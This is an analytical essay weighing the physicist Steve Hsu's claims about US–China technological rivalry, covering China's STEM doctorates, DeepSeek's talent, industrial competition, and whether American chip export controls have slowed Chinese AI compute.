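# Steve Hsu on US–China competition in AI and technology

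## Who Steve Hsu is and how he says China should be studied

Steve Hsu (born 1966) is an American theoretical physicist at Michigan State University who studies black holes and quantum information. He has been writing about China's rise since 2004. On his blog, Information Processing, and his podcast, Manifold, he argues that the United States and China have entered a long contest for technological and military leadership, and that Americans underrate China. His reports of private talks with Chinese scientists, investors and chip engineers have an audience well outside physics, including people who work on the risks of advanced AI.

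Hsu earned his doctorate at Berkeley in 1991, taught at Yale and the University of Oregon, and became Michigan State's vice president for research in 2012. In February 2022 he told the political commentator Richard Hanania, in *The Future of Humanity Is IVF Babies and Chinese Domination*, that the university was by then spending about $700 million a year on research. His appointment was controversial from the start because he had endorsed research into raising human intelligence by genetic modification and had described race as a valid biological category. He resigned in June 2020 at the university president's request, after the graduate students' union called for his removal. He said he disagreed with the decision, and he kept his professorship.

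He has also founded several companies. SafeWeb, started in 2000, let people browse the web anonymously, and Hsu promoted it as a way to help open up China. Genomic Prediction tests embryos for IVF patients, and SuperFocus, founded in 2023, builds AI systems for businesses. In 2013 he was a scientific adviser to BGI, the Chinese genomics institute.

The blog began in 2004, and Hsu (2024) announced its move to the publishing platform Substack on 12 May 2024. By then he had filed 249 posts under "China". The earliest available one on Chinese technology, *China climbing value chain* (Hsu, 2004), dates from 23 November 2004. In it, Hsu told readers who thought of China as a source of cheap labour that they would be surprised how quickly it was moving into advanced work. He pointed to Matsushita, the Japanese maker of Panasonic goods, which was hiring hundreds of Chinese engineers for new research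 centres, and to Vodafone, which seemed likely to buy 3G equipment from Huawei. He warned that Korea and Taiwan might lose their leads in flat screens or chipmaking. Chinese firms have since overtaken Korean ones in LCD panels, but Taiwan still leads in chips.

In June 2007, Hsu (2007) reposted an article on Beijing's technology park in *China's Silicon Valley*. In the article, a Cisco manager insisted that Huawei "did not get there just by copying". Hsu added that he had once visited the park, but too briefly to look around properly. He says he has called US–China rivalry unavoidable for over a decade. The two posts show that his interest in Chinese industry is at least that old, but they don't forecast a clash between governments. He made that forecast plainly in 2022, when he told Hanania he was afraid the two countries would end up in a cold war.

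Hsu gave his fullest statement in *Letter from Shanghai*, in November 2024, at the end of a three-week trip. He called the contest between the United States and China the most important thing that will happen in human affairs over the next twenty years. "Everything else is secondary," he said, including the war in Gaza and a possible American war with Iran. He expects the two powers to compete in weapons, semiconductors, AI and genetic engineering, and the competition to drive investment and invention everywhere, unless it ends in a world war.

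Nobody can check this ranking before the 2040s, and Hsu gives no measure of importance for checking it even then. The ranking also treats AI as one of several areas of US–China competition, a judgement many people in the AI field would reject. Someone who expects AGI (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work) within a few years would see AGI as the larger development and US–China rivalry as one of the conditions under which it arrives.

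### The dispute over chips

The practical dispute is over export controls. In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips, chiefly Nvidia's, and the machines that make such chips. The aim was to limit China's compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Washington has since revised the rules several times, mostly to tighten them, though in 2025 it eased them for some Nvidia chips. The Netherlands and Japan have also restricted exports by their own makers of chipmaking machines. The Dutch firm ASML is the only seller of machines for EUV lithography, which uses extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest chip patterns, and it cannot ship them to China. SMIC, mainland China's leading contract chipmaker, therefore has to use an older generation of machines.

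Hawks want to hold back China's AI and keep an American lead. Part of their case is that the first country to build AGI could gain a permanent advantage over its rivals, so even a few years' delay would matter a great deal. The Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* (2026) disputes this, arguing that AI development has no finish line and that competitors can copy each advance, and noting that America's monopoly on nuclear weapons lasted only four years. Doves want restraint and cooperation, and for a time governments were building some of the institutions for it. Late in 2024 their AI safety institutes met in San Francisco to compare ideas of what makes a model safe. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Real AI Race Isn't About Models, It's About Compute* recalls that the Trump administration then turned away from the subject and calls 2025 "kind of a dead year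 for safety".

Hsu accepts that the US and China are rivals, and has said one could call him a China hawk for that, but he thinks the controls are a mistake based on a poor understanding of China.

### The China knowledge problem

He calls the root of that poor understanding the China knowledge problem. Hsu begins with distance and language. China is far away and culturally unfamiliar, and an American who cannot read Chinese well has no way to pick up a Chinese newspaper and compare it with an American one. Then there is the speed of change. Someone who was the world's best expert on China ten or fifteen years ago and stopped paying attention would now be badly wrong, Hsu argues, because incomes, technology and schooling have all moved so far. Many more young Chinese go to university than their parents did, so that even a sound impression of the older generation misleads about the younger.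 (He speaks of growth of 6 to 8 per cent a year. That is generous for the period just before his trip, when the official figure was about 5.)

The last obstacle is the press. Hsu says he often meets people who distrust what the large newspapers print about Gaza or Russia but believe whatever they read about China in *The Economist*, the *Financial Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* or the *New York Times*. He thinks the coverage of China is just as distorted and also follows an editorial agenda. He advises people to hold their opinions about China loosely and visit the country or, if they cannot travel, watch videos by people who do.

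Distance, language and speed are good reasons for an outsider to be unsure about China, but they give no reason to think it is stronger than it appears, since a person who knows little can err in either direction. Only the complaint about the press gives such a reason, because if newspapers consistently portray China too negatively, readers should adjust their estimates upwards. Hsu's conclusion that Americans *underrate* China therefore depends on that complaint and whatever evidence he offers himself.

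His complaint has some independent support. The China analyst Dan Wang, a guest on Manifold whose book *Breakneck* Hsu recommends, writes in his *2025 letter* of reporters who fly into China, file a story on something that looks deranged and leave "without moving past caricature". But Wang is criticizing haste, which is a less serious charge than having an agenda and could also apply to a visitor on a three-week trip. Hsu also leaves out the Chinese government's role. In 2020 it expelled more than a dozen American journalists from the *New York Times*, the *Wall Street Journal* and the *Washington Post*, which is one reason for coverage from a distance. Hsu's own record suggests that the papers are better than he allows, since his surprising and largely correct 2004 forecast drew mainly on *Wall Street Journal* articles.

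In a more recent episode, *Venture Capital and Technology in China with Bohan Lou* (2026), Hsu brought up a *Financial Times* article which, as he remembered it, claimed that basically no venture money was going into Chinese start-ups. He said the reporter had been heavily criticised for it. Lou, a Shanghai-born investor who works in Silicon Valley, had not read the article but did not dismiss it. He said that Chinese investors still put up money, but foreign funds had cut back and capital was scarcer than in America. He added that founders in China sometimes have to pledge their personal assets, and that some end up in court or even in prison when a company fails. The article as Hsu summarised it was too strong, but, awkwardly for him, his own guest confirmed that the trouble it described was real.

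Hsu's other method needs neither reporters nor travel. He and Hanania agreed in 2022 that non-specialists should ignore both theories and experts and follow a few important measurements over time. That is sensible, provided one does the arithmetic. In *Letter from Shanghai*, Hsu says that money goes about twice as far in China as the exchange rate implies, and that the World Bank's price adjustment gives a similar result. He concludes that China's economy is around one and a half times the size of America's, perhaps twice. At market exchange rates, China's output in 2024 was roughly $18.7 trillion and America's $29.2 trillion, a ratio of 0.64. Doubling that gives 1.28, and the World Bank's own price-adjusted figures also give about 1.3. Hsu gets to 1.5 or 2 by giving more weight to physical production and less to services. That weighting is defensible, particularly in an argument about military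 strength, but the World Bank's figures do not support the higher numbers.

### "More like Singapore"

In his 2026 conversation with Lou, Hsu said that people who know very little about China should understand that its system is "more like Singapore than it is like North Korea". He had just described well-informed Americans, some of them successful founders, who arrive in China and are shocked to find that people do not live in fear of the secret police. The police he has met seem mild to him, like a college chemistry teacher. Cameras are everywhere, and he adds that they monitor the officers too. Hsu has long been interested in the comparison with Singapore. The outline of his earlier episode *China Today* includes Singapore as a model for China's development and exchanges between the two countries' leaders.

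The remark is fair as a description of daily life. Chinese people start companies, change jobs and take foreign holidays in enormous numbers, and ordinary North Koreans can do none of these things. But the remark is very inaccurate about political freedom. Freedom House, an American organisation that scores countries out of 100 for political rights and civil liberties, gave Singapore 48 in its 2024 report, China 9 and North Korea 3. Singapore restricts protest and pressures its press, but it holds elections in which opposition parties win seats, and its residents can open Google or the *New York Times*. China has no competitive national elections. It blocks both sites, as well as YouTube, which Hsu recommends to his listeners for learning about the country.

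Hsu sees little of this side of China on his visits. He followed the 2024 American election from a mountain in Yunnan on an American phone plan, which he says bypasses the Chinese firewall. Most of the people near him had no such connection. As a foreign professor, he is also unlikely to encounter the police the way a dissident or human-rights lawyer does.

The same weakness does more harm when Hsu discusses Xinjiang, the western region where the United States government accuses China of genocide against the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people. He calls the idea ridiculous, arguing that travellers cycle through the region for weeks, film what they see and would surely notice the tension. But cyclists do not see inside detention centres. The UN human rights office, which drew on interviews with former detainees and on Chinese official documents, concluded in August 2022 that the mass detentions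 may amount to crimes against humanity. It did not use the word genocide, and there is a serious argument about whether that word fits, which travel videos cannot settle.

### How far to trust his sources

Hsu is closer to his subject on chips and AI, and few American commentators on export controls have had similar access in China. During the 2024 trip he lectured at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and met venture capitalists in Beijing. In Shanghai, readers of his blog introduced him to senior people at SMIC, who hosted him for a hot pot dinner. He spent much of the spring of 2026 at Tsinghua University in Beijing.

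The information he brings back is harder to use, partly because he repeatedly tells listeners that he cannot share what he learned about SMIC or about SMEE, a Shanghai company that is trying to build lithography machines. He does report that scientists, investors and business people all showed "quiet confidence" that the United States could not stop China's rise. He may well be reporting accurately what they said, but executives at a company under sanctions have good reason to sound confident to an American podcaster, and people who seek Hsu out because they like his blog are not representative of the industry. Lou met Chinese founders and investors in 2026 and came away with a different impression, that they still looked up to America and saw its advantages clearly.

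One story from the trip suggests that Hsu will accept thin evidence. He asked at the Academy of Sciences about a rumour that the physicist Yu Min, the father of China's hydrogen bomb, found a better design than the American one. Hsu now reports that someone "who claimed to know" confirmed it, but he also says that, as far as he knew, none of the professors he spoke to did classified work. Because he tells his listeners this, they can discount the story. It would be unwise to give his undisclosed conversations about chips more weight than this one.

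To his credit, Hsu reports things that do not suit his case. He says that Chinese universities reward the number of papers over deep ideas, and that China may not have its own EUV machine for years.

Hsu's guests challenge him less than they might. His guest on *Letter from Beijing, with Han Feizi* is a pseudonymous *Asia Times* columnist and, Hsu says, a fan of the show. Hsu has released several episodes jointly with a British podcast whose listed themes include the decline of the US empire. Hanania wrote that he and Hsu found little to disagree about in their conversation. Exceptions in the episode list on Manifold's *Stephen Hsu* page include Patrick McGee, a longtime *Financial Times* reporter, and Kyle Chan, a Princeton researcher on industrial policy. Hsu also says he has argued the matter with the Biden officials who wrote the chip rules.

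Hsu also has possible financial conflicts of interest. He runs an AI company and advises venture capital and other investment firms, which his podcast biography does not name. He also uses his episode notes to advertise jobs for friends at Mechanize, a start-up that sells training environments to the top AI labs. Most of these ties seem to be to the American AI industry, so they give him no obvious reason to praise China. But he predicts that Western investors will move money into China over the next decade, and listeners cannot know whether any of the firms he advises would profit from that.

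Hsu's accounts of the mood in Shanghai and the confidential briefings rest on his word, but others can check the evidence for many of his larger claims. Official statistics show how many engineers China trains, outside laboratories can take apart a Huawei phone to see what SMIC has managed to make, and anyone can download a Chinese open-weight model (one whose trained parameters are published) and compare it with an American one.

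## China's scientists, engineers and industrial competition

Hsu thinks the same few causes explain why China is advancing in electric cars, robots, cancer drugs and chips at the same time. He listed three in September 2025, in Manifold's *Kyle Chan on the Future of US-China Competition*: a huge supply of young engineers, a government that knows which fields deserve funding, and that government's willingness to let the market determine which firms survive. The supply of engineers matters most in his account. Hsu argues that many more young Chinese now get a good education, that the best of them increasingly stay in China for their doctorates, and that many Chinese research groups work close to the frontier.

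### How many scientists and engineers

The best-known forecast comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Zwetsloot, Corrigan and colleagues (2021), in *China is Fast Outpacing U.S. STEM PhD Growth*, projected that in 2025 Chinese universities would award 77,179 doctorates in science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM), and American universities 39,959. They based the Chinese figure on the education ministry's annual count of students starting doctorates. The number of graduates was about 93 per cent of the number of entrants six years earlier, so they applied that ratio to the 83,134 entrants of 2019. The United States publishes no such count, so they assumed that recent growth of 2.85 per cent a year would continue.

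China seems to have met or exceeded the forecast. *America's Innovation Future Is at Risk Without STEM Growth*, from the Washington think tank ITIF, reports that China awarded 50,970 STEM doctorates in 2022 and the United States 33,820. Those figures appear to leave out medicine. Excluding medicine, Zwetsloot and colleagues had expected China's total to rise from 39,830 in 2019 to 59,053 in 2025, with most of the growth at the end, but more than half of that increase had already happened by 2022. But Global Times' *China had 3.65 million graduate students on campus in 2022* cites a ministry figure of 75,200 new doctoral graduates in all fields for 2023. If four-fifths of them were in STEM, as in earlier years, China was almost exactly on target.

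The size of China's lead in STEM doctorates depends on which fields are counted. ITIF's figures show China 50 per cent ahead. NCSES, the American government's science statistics agency, also includes the social sciences, which are more popular in America. It counts 53,000 doctorates for China in 2022 and 45,000 for the United States in 2023, a Chinese lead of 18 per cent. Per head of population, America awards nearly three times as many STEM doctorates as China. Hsu told Chan that China roughly equals the rest of the world combined on almost every measure of human capital. That is clearly not true of doctorates, since the United States alone awards 85 per cent as many as China by NCSES's count.

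The comparison also depends on how foreign students are counted. They earned about 42 per cent of American STEM doctorates in the 2010s, and without them China's projected lead for 2025 grows to more than three to one. But 68 per cent of them are still in the country after about ten years, according to AAU, an association of American research universities. Subtracting only those who leave gives a ratio of about 2.2 to one, which better reflects how many trained people each country ends up with, provided America keeps letting foreign graduates stay.

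Hsu also sees a difference in quality. He guesses, without giving data, that only a quarter of American computer science graduates know enough mathematics to read a research paper on language models, and that most Chinese ones do. School tests offer some indirect support. In 2018 the OECD's PISA test of 15-year-olds covered four regions of mainland China (Beijing, Shanghai, Jiangsu and Zhejiang). About 44 per cent of students there reached the top two levels in mathematics, against 8 per cent in the United States. The Chinese sample represented roughly a million teenagers and the American one 3.5 million, so the four regions, with about 180 million people, had some 440,000 students at those levels, against 280,000 in the whole United States. These regions are among the richest in China, though, so their results can't be generalised to the country's other 1.2 billion people.

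Rural children fare much worse. *How China's Human Capital Impacts Its National Competitiveness* (2022, updated 2024), from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites studies that found delays in thinking, language or social skills in about half of rural infants and toddlers. Over two-thirds of Chinese children come from rural areas. CSIS also points out that as few as 37 per cent of working-age Chinese adults have finished high school, a smaller share than in Mexico. That is a weaker objection to Hsu, because many of those adults left school decades ago and his claim is about the young. China can have both a very large elite and a poorly schooled majority. A few hundred thousand excellent graduates may be enough for AI research, but a modern factory economy needs tens of millions of competent technicians.

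### Do the best stay?

DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model unsettled American markets in January 2025, offers a way to check Hsu's second claim. Zegart and Johnston (2025), in *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI’s Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, looked up the 223 people credited on the company's five main papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, and traced their careers through the institutions listed on their publications. They found affiliations for 201 people, of whom 111 (55 per cent) had only ever been at Chinese institutions. Another 49 (24 per cent) had at some point had an American affiliation, most of them for just one year. The core team had more experience abroad. Of the 28 people with usable records who had worked on all five papers, half had spent time outside China.

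OpenAlex seems to have mixed up people who share a name. The American affiliations include Pfizer, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas, where language-model engineers would be unlikely to work. Zegart and Johnston also describe DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, as moving repeatedly between China and the United States, although he is known for having studied and built his career in Hangzhou. Merging two people's records adds institutions, so this error probably makes the home-trained share look too small. But the data would miss a master's degree abroad that led to no publication, which would make the share look too large. The 55 per cent figure is best read as "roughly half or more".

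That is still good evidence for Hsu, because a Chinese company built a leading AI lab mainly with people from Chinese universities. But anyone who left for California and stayed would not be on DeepSeek's author list, so the study cannot show how many of the best leave. In January 2026, on the Manifold episode *Industrial Maximalism and Its Discontents*, Dan Wang recalled research by Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment in which about 90 per cent of leading AI researchers in America had remained there.

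Wang thinks insecurity drives many successful Chinese to look for a way out. A business that depends on one senior official may collapse when he falls, and Wang told Hsu that the party had disciplined around a million officials in the previous year. Hsu accepts that such people exist but knows many others who feel that now is the time to return to China. His best source is a Californian doctoral student at Tsinghua, who finds Beijing livelier than Stanford because Chinese companies let academics share in frontier work. Hsu admits that this is one data point. He says the scale of departures could change his mind, because China would still have an overwhelming advantage after losing a tenth of its top people but might not after losing half. Neither he nor Wang had a figure for how many are leaving.

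### Near the frontier, with a "mafia"

The Nature Index covers a selected list of journals. In the year to May 2025, seven of the ten institutions with the most papers in the index were Chinese, and Harvard came second. Zwetsloot and colleagues had already noted that, in several branches of AI, authors in China were writing more of the most-cited papers than Americans were.

Hsu could judge ability in physics for himself. In 2024 he lectured in Shanghai and Beijing on how information escapes from an evaporating black hole, and at each talk he noticed one listener who really understood the work. The listener in Beijing was a student finishing his doctorate at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The one in Shanghai was an Indian postdoc who had trained under a well-known Indian physicist, so only the Beijing student is an example of what Chinese universities produce.

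At the lunch in Shanghai, the senior professors took Hsu to a private dining room while the postdoc went to the cafeteria with the students, and Hsu and the postdoc never spoke again. Hsu describes a system in which pay and promotion depend on the number of papers, the journals and the citations, and in which powerful professors push their own former students ahead of everyone else. He calls this mafia-like. Professors he met told him it was holding China back from the top level in fundamental science. The system is also a reason for caution about the Nature Index, since universities that reward published papers will tend to get more of them.

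Hsu added that Western universities have the same fault and that it is getting worse there. He thinks it hurts China only where someone has to come up with a new concept and colleagues have to recognise its value. China has no trouble building huge neutrino detectors or doing applied science, where the goal is clear and the state can organise people around it. He told Chan that even a moderately competent government can pick the right fields if it listens to specialists.

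Some Chinese scientists are trying to fix the system. The investor Bohan Lou told Hsu about a dinner in 2026 with neuroscientists who had given up senior posts in America to return to China. They wanted a Chinese counterpart to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which funds risky research over long periods.

Wang is more optimistic than Hsu about Chinese originality, at least in industry. He wants to drop the idea that the West invents and China only scales up, because factory workers invent things every day. But he thinks political freedom matters more for science than Hsu does. Hsu calls the link between a country's politics and its science very tenuous, and remembers Soviet physicists who came to America in the 1990s and missed the old system. Wang agrees that money matters a lot, and cites the historian Loren Graham, who judged that the loss of funding after 1991 did Soviet science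 more harm than Stalin's purges. Still, Wang thinks that freer societies get better science in the end and that American science was better than Soviet science in most ways. The émigrés Hsu remembers are a poor sample for settling this, because they were the stars of the Soviet system and had survived it.

### "Hyper-capitalist" below the top

Hsu accepts that the Chinese state sets priorities from above, but he told Lou that below that level every part of the economy is "insanely competitive". Lou said that when a passenger orders a car on a Chinese app, some thirty companies may bid for the ride in an instant auction. At a drone fair in Shenzhen, Lou found about 200 competitors in every niche and doubted that any of them made money. Firms that survive this competition have to sell abroad, where they crush local rivals that have never faced anything like it.

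Venture capital is also harsher in China. Besides the personal liability that Lou described, founders may have to promise investors their money back, with a minimum return, within six to eight years. American funds typically expect to wait ten to fifteen. A struggling American start-up can often sell itself to a larger company, but Chinese technology giants prefer to copy the product, so a stock-market listing in Hong Kong is almost the only exit. Hsu concludes that in this narrow sense China is more capitalist than America, because the people who supply the capital have more power than the founders. He adds that American inventors once had to pledge their houses too.

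However, much of that capital belongs to the state. Lou said that the funds that impose the most conditions raise their money from provinces and cities. He also described Manus, an AI start-up that moved from China to Singapore, took American investment and sold itself to Meta. The Chinese government disliked the precedent, and the deal had to be unwound. The government's power to cancel such a sale limits how far China can be called hyper-capitalist.

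Wang agrees with Hsu almost entirely about the competition itself. He has called its ferocity probably the most underrated part of the Chinese system, and he linked it to low profits and a Shanghai share index that has been mostly flat for twenty years. Chan broadly agrees too, but he puts more stress on the state's role in creating the conditions for it. He told Hsu that DeepSeek is a private company, but its researchers came through universities that had received public money for AI. In his research on railways, Chan found that China built its high-speed lines through project companies of a hundred people or fewer with real authority, while in India even mundane decisions were made at the top. He is also franker than Hsu about the drawbacks, saying that China tends to invest too much and build the same thing several times over, which one can call an appetite for risk or waste.

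### How large the economy is, and what could hold it back

Fierce competition is one reason money goes so far in China. On a mountain in Yunnan, Hsu could rent a canister of oxygen for 10 yuan, about $1.50. But doubling the size of China's economy, an adjustment Hsu discussed with Han Feizi, only makes it about 1.3 times as large as America's. Physical production, to which Hsu gives extra weight, supports his case better. China's manufacturing output is about 1.6 times America's even at market exchange rates, and it generates more than twice as much electricity.

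The adjustment is right for engineers' salaries, which China pays in yuan at Chinese prices, but not for a Dutch lithography machine or an Nvidia chip, which costs a Chinese buyer at least as much as it costs anyone else. And because China has four times as many people as the United States, even an economy 1.3 times as large leaves the average Chinese person with less than a third of an American's income.

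Weak demand at home is a more immediate problem. Lou said that the economy had not been doing as well since the pandemic and that technology, a small part of it, was almost the only bright spot. Factory prices in China fell for more than three years from October 2022. Competition toughens firms but also leaves them with thin profits and more goods than Chinese households will buy, so their success depends on foreign governments keeping markets open. Lu Feng, a political economist at Peking University whose work Hsu discussed with Chan, rejects this criticism. He wants China to build more industry and denies that it has too much capacity, even in steel.

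The supply of graduates may also be exceeding demand. Zou (2025), in *China to have 12.7 million new college graduates next year*, reported that the education ministry was asking universities to help graduates find jobs. Zhang (2024), in *China's Graduate Student Enrollment Surged 62% in Past Six Years*, put doctoral admissions for 2023 at about 153,300, up 83 per cent in six years. If these students finish at the same rate as earlier ones, China will award more than 140,000 doctorates in 2029. Academics quoted in Times Higher Education's *China's PhD expansion 'delays' graduate employment challenges* (2024) worry that many graduates will struggle to find work. Some studies suggest that most Chinese PhDs already do little or no research in their jobs, though the same is true of more than half of American ones. China may be training too many engineering PhDs and too few technicians. CSIS cites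 a Chinese government forecast that ten key manufacturing industries would be short of nearly 30 million skilled workers by 2025.

China's population is also shrinking. The United Nations expects it to fall by about a tenth by 2050. CSIS repeats a prediction that it could fall by nearly half by then, but that date must be a mistake. Births fell from 13.6 per thousand people in 2016 to 6.4 in 2023. The cost of supporting old people will rise long before this drop in births affects the supply of new researchers. Children born in 2016 turn 18 in 2034, and those born in 2023 will not finish doctorates until about 2050, after the twenty years Hsu is talking about.

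## Whether chip export controls slow China down

Hsu thinks American export controls have done China's chip industry a favour. His argument has four premises:

1. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign equipment, so Chinese equipment makers had too few customers.
2. The controls pushed the chipmakers into buying Chinese equipment all at once. None of them would have taken that risk alone, so Washington solved a coordination problem for them (one in which many parties would gain by changing course together but none gains by moving first).
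3. Once they had customers, the Chinese suppliers improved fast.
4. AGI was not close enough for a lead of a few years to be decisive.

If all four are true, Washington traded a lasting hold over Chinese industry for a short lead of little value. But the controls might still leave China with much less compute today, even if they also make it self-reliant sooner.

### How Hsu arrived at the argument

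Hsu did not yet hold this view in 2022, when he told Jon Y, who makes the YouTube channel Asianometry in Taipei, that he was "of two minds" about whether China could catch up in chips. He thought China had plenty of engineers, money and organisation, but few industries were as competitive as chipmaking, and EUV lithography had taken some twenty years to get working. Jon Y came closer to Hsu's later view. He said that lithography machines from the Shanghai company SMEE worked but could not compete commercially unless something drastic happened, such as China losing access to ASML's older machines. He also warned that people can tell little from the first two or three years of a drive to replace imports about whether it will succeed.

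In late summer 2023, after the October 2022 controls, Huawei launched the Mate 60, a phone with a 7-nanometre chip that SMIC had apparently made. Hsu discussed it that September with TP Huang, a computer scientist who follows Chinese industry. Drawing on his experience of founding companies, Hsu said that a good start-up can usually match a big firm's existing product. Its main problem is that customers worry it will run out of money or fail to deliver enough machines. Once SMIC could not buy American equipment, he suggested, Chinese suppliers no longer had to overcome that worry. He added that he was not sure this was the case, and that it might apply only to parts of the production chain.

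Hsu had dropped the caveat by November 2024. In *Letter from Shanghai*, he called the controls stupid and said many people in China had told him that the controls had only helped Chinese companies. He added that the Biden administration thought AGI was imminent and hoped to "kneecap" China just before it arrived.

Hsu later debated the question with Ryan Fedasiuk, a former State Department adviser on China, in The Spectator's *Have America’s chips controls backfired?* Hsu had earlier told Huang that the controls could not cripple China's military, because weapons use much older chips and even the chips that train language models were only 7-nanometre ones. He is right about most weapons, but China's military also buys AI chips. In 2022 Fedasiuk and two colleagues at Georgetown went through its public purchasing records and found that nearly all the AI chips they could identify were American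 designs. The 7-nanometre chip Hsu had in mind, Nvidia's A100, was also three years old by 2023 and already had a successor built on a finer process.

### What the phone chip showed

"7-nanometre" is the name of a generation of chips, not the size of any part. Light with a shorter wavelength can print finer lines. EUV machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, while SMIC's deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines use 193. To make a 7-nanometre chip with DUV, SMIC has to split a pattern into several coarser ones and print them one after another, a technique called multi-patterning. Every extra exposure takes time and money, and a slight misalignment ruins the chip.

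SMIC's achievement surprised many people in Washington, but TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's chips, had also used DUV machines to produce its first 7-nanometre chips in 2018. The Mate 60 therefore showed that SMIC was about five years behind TSMC and had not yet reached the generations of chips for which EUV matters most.

The phone is also weak evidence of what the controls did. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* dates SMIC's 7-nanometre production to 2022, and the Canadian firm TechInsights had found such a chip in a bitcoin-mining machine that July, three months before the controls. Foreign toolmakers and software firms also helped to build the phone, as Zhang and Schneider (2023) discussed on the podcast ChinaTalk. Huang told Hsu that anyone surprised by the phone should rethink how advanced China's industry had already been in October 2022. That seems right, and it means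 that less of the progress could have come from the controls, though Huang also believed the controls had made SMIC work more closely with AMEC, a Chinese maker of etching machines.

One working phone chip is weak evidence about AI, where volume and yield (the share of chips on a wafer that work) matter more. Jon Y had explained to Hsu that yield is hard to keep high because a 3-nanometre process has about 80 layers, each needing 15 to 20 steps. If each of 1,200 steps ruined one chip in a thousand, only 30 per cent would survive.

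Nobody outside Huawei and SMIC knew the yield of the Mate 60's chip. Some people guessed 10 per cent, but Huang guessed above 70, based on a rumour that Huawei planned to sell 60 million phones the next year. Huawei could have afforded even a mediocre yield, because it no longer had to pay Qualcomm up to $180 for each phone's main chip.

AI chips are much larger than phone chips, so a defect is more likely to land on one. If defects fall at random, the yield is e^(−AD), where A is the chip's area and D is the number of defects per unit of area. The Mate 60's chip measures about 110 square millimetres. A process that yields 70 per cent at that size would yield about 14 per cent for an AI chip of 600 square millimetres. Actual yields are higher because chipmakers can switch off a faulty section and still sell the chip, but SMIC still has to process many more wafers to get the same number of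 good chips.

Huang did not expect volume to be a problem. He told Hsu that phones need several hundred million chips, whereas China would need "maybe a few hundred thousand GPUs" for AI. Hsu replied, "Exactly." That estimate was far too low. By the end of 2025 the leading American labs and cloud companies each had millions of GPUs.

### Did the controls create the customers?

The premise that Chinese chipmakers preferred foreign tools is well supported. Huang described a new SMIC plant in Beijing that the company wanted to equip without American machines. The staff responsible for yield objected. They could get 90 per cent of 28-nanometre chips to work with tools from Applied Materials, an American company, but only 75 per cent with Chinese tools. They expected to be penalised for the difference, the kind of incentive that keeps local suppliers out of the market.

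But SMIC's managers, fearing sanctions, overruled them before the October 2022 rules. Washington had blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020. The move to Chinese suppliers was already under way by then, and it remained gradual afterwards. The controls covered equipment for advanced chips, so Chinese plants kept buying and stockpiling foreign machines for older ones. More than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 were to China. Hsu's mechanism probably worked for certain tools in SMIC's most advanced plants. He said roughly that in 2023, but later dropped the caveat.

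The Chinese suppliers improved faster on some machines than on others. Huang was impressed by AMEC's etching tools, but progress in lithography has been much slower. According to Hyperdimensional's *Artifacts of a Busy Week*, the restrictions on lithography, which President Trump took up in 2019, are widely seen as the most important obstacle to making leading-edge chips in China. In December 2025 Reuters reported that a team in Shenzhen that included former ASML engineers had built a prototype EUV machine. The machine generated extreme ultraviolet light but had not yet made a working chip. The government wanted chips from it by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. McGuire, a former White House official, discussed the reports in CSIS's *China's EUV Manhattan Project and Export Control Mythbusting with Chris McGuire*. The reports fit Hsu's expectation of a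 long wait.

SMIC has meanwhile used DUV to make more advanced chips. TechInsights examined a newer Huawei phone chip at the end of 2025 and found that it was made with a finer process than SMIC's earlier 7-nanometre one, though still well short of what TSMC calls 5-nanometre.

None of this progress shows how Chinese suppliers would have done without the controls. Beijing had been putting state money into chips since 2014, and it can also steer customers towards local products. In 2025, when Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weakened Nvidia chip designed for China, the Chinese government blocked imports. McGuire thinks this was almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips, since Chinese companies were so short of compute. Hsu's theory suggests that Beijing instead wanted Huawei to keep its customers. If so, Beijing agrees with Hsu about what local suppliers need. But since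 Beijing can order companies to buy Chinese chips, it may not have needed US controls to secure customers for those suppliers.

### How much compute China has

The most detailed argument against Hsu is Chris McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, written for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025. McGuire took each chip's performance from plans that Nvidia and Huawei had published that year and multiplied it by the number of chips he expected each company to make. For Huawei, he calculated a middle case, which used the highest public estimates of its 2025 output and assumed rapid growth, and a high case, which doubled those estimates.

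| McGuire's assumptions and results | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia chips (millions) | 4.5 | 6.75 | 10.1 |
| Huawei chips, middle case (millions) | 0.4 | 1 | 2 |
| Huawei chips, high case (millions) | 0.8 | 2 | 4 |
| Huawei's total computing power as a share of Nvidia's, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

The share falls even though Huawei's output rises fivefold, because Nvidia also makes more chips and improves them faster. In McGuire's comparison, Nvidia's best chip was about five times as powerful as Huawei's in 2025 and would be seventeen times as powerful by late 2027. Memory is another bottleneck, besides SMIC. AI chips need stacks of very fast memory, which Washington restricted in December 2024. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei could get 1.5 million processor dies in 2025 but would have enough memory to finish only 200,000 to 300,000 chips.

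McGuire worked on technology at the National Security Council from 2022 to 2024, when the White House was writing and tightening the controls, so he is judging his own side's policy. One of his comparisons also makes Huawei look worse than it should. He notes that the chips it planned for 2026 would be less powerful than its best existing one, but his measure does not count the speed gained by using low-precision numbers, which the new chips handle better. His broad result does not depend on such details, because even his high case, which doubles the highest public figures for Huawei, leaves it at a twentieth of Nvidia.

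The gap looks smaller in *Securing the AGI Laurel*, in which CSIS used industry data to project that the United States would have 14.3 million AI accelerators (chips built for AI work) and China 4.6 million by the end of 2025. About 2.7 million of China's were weakened Nvidia chips, including 1.9 million that CSIS expected it to buy in 2024 and 2025, before Beijing rejected the H20. China's total excludes smuggled chips and those that Chinese firms rent abroad. The projection also counts every chip equally, although Nvidia's H200 has more than six times the processing power of an H20, so America's lead in computing power was larger than three to one.

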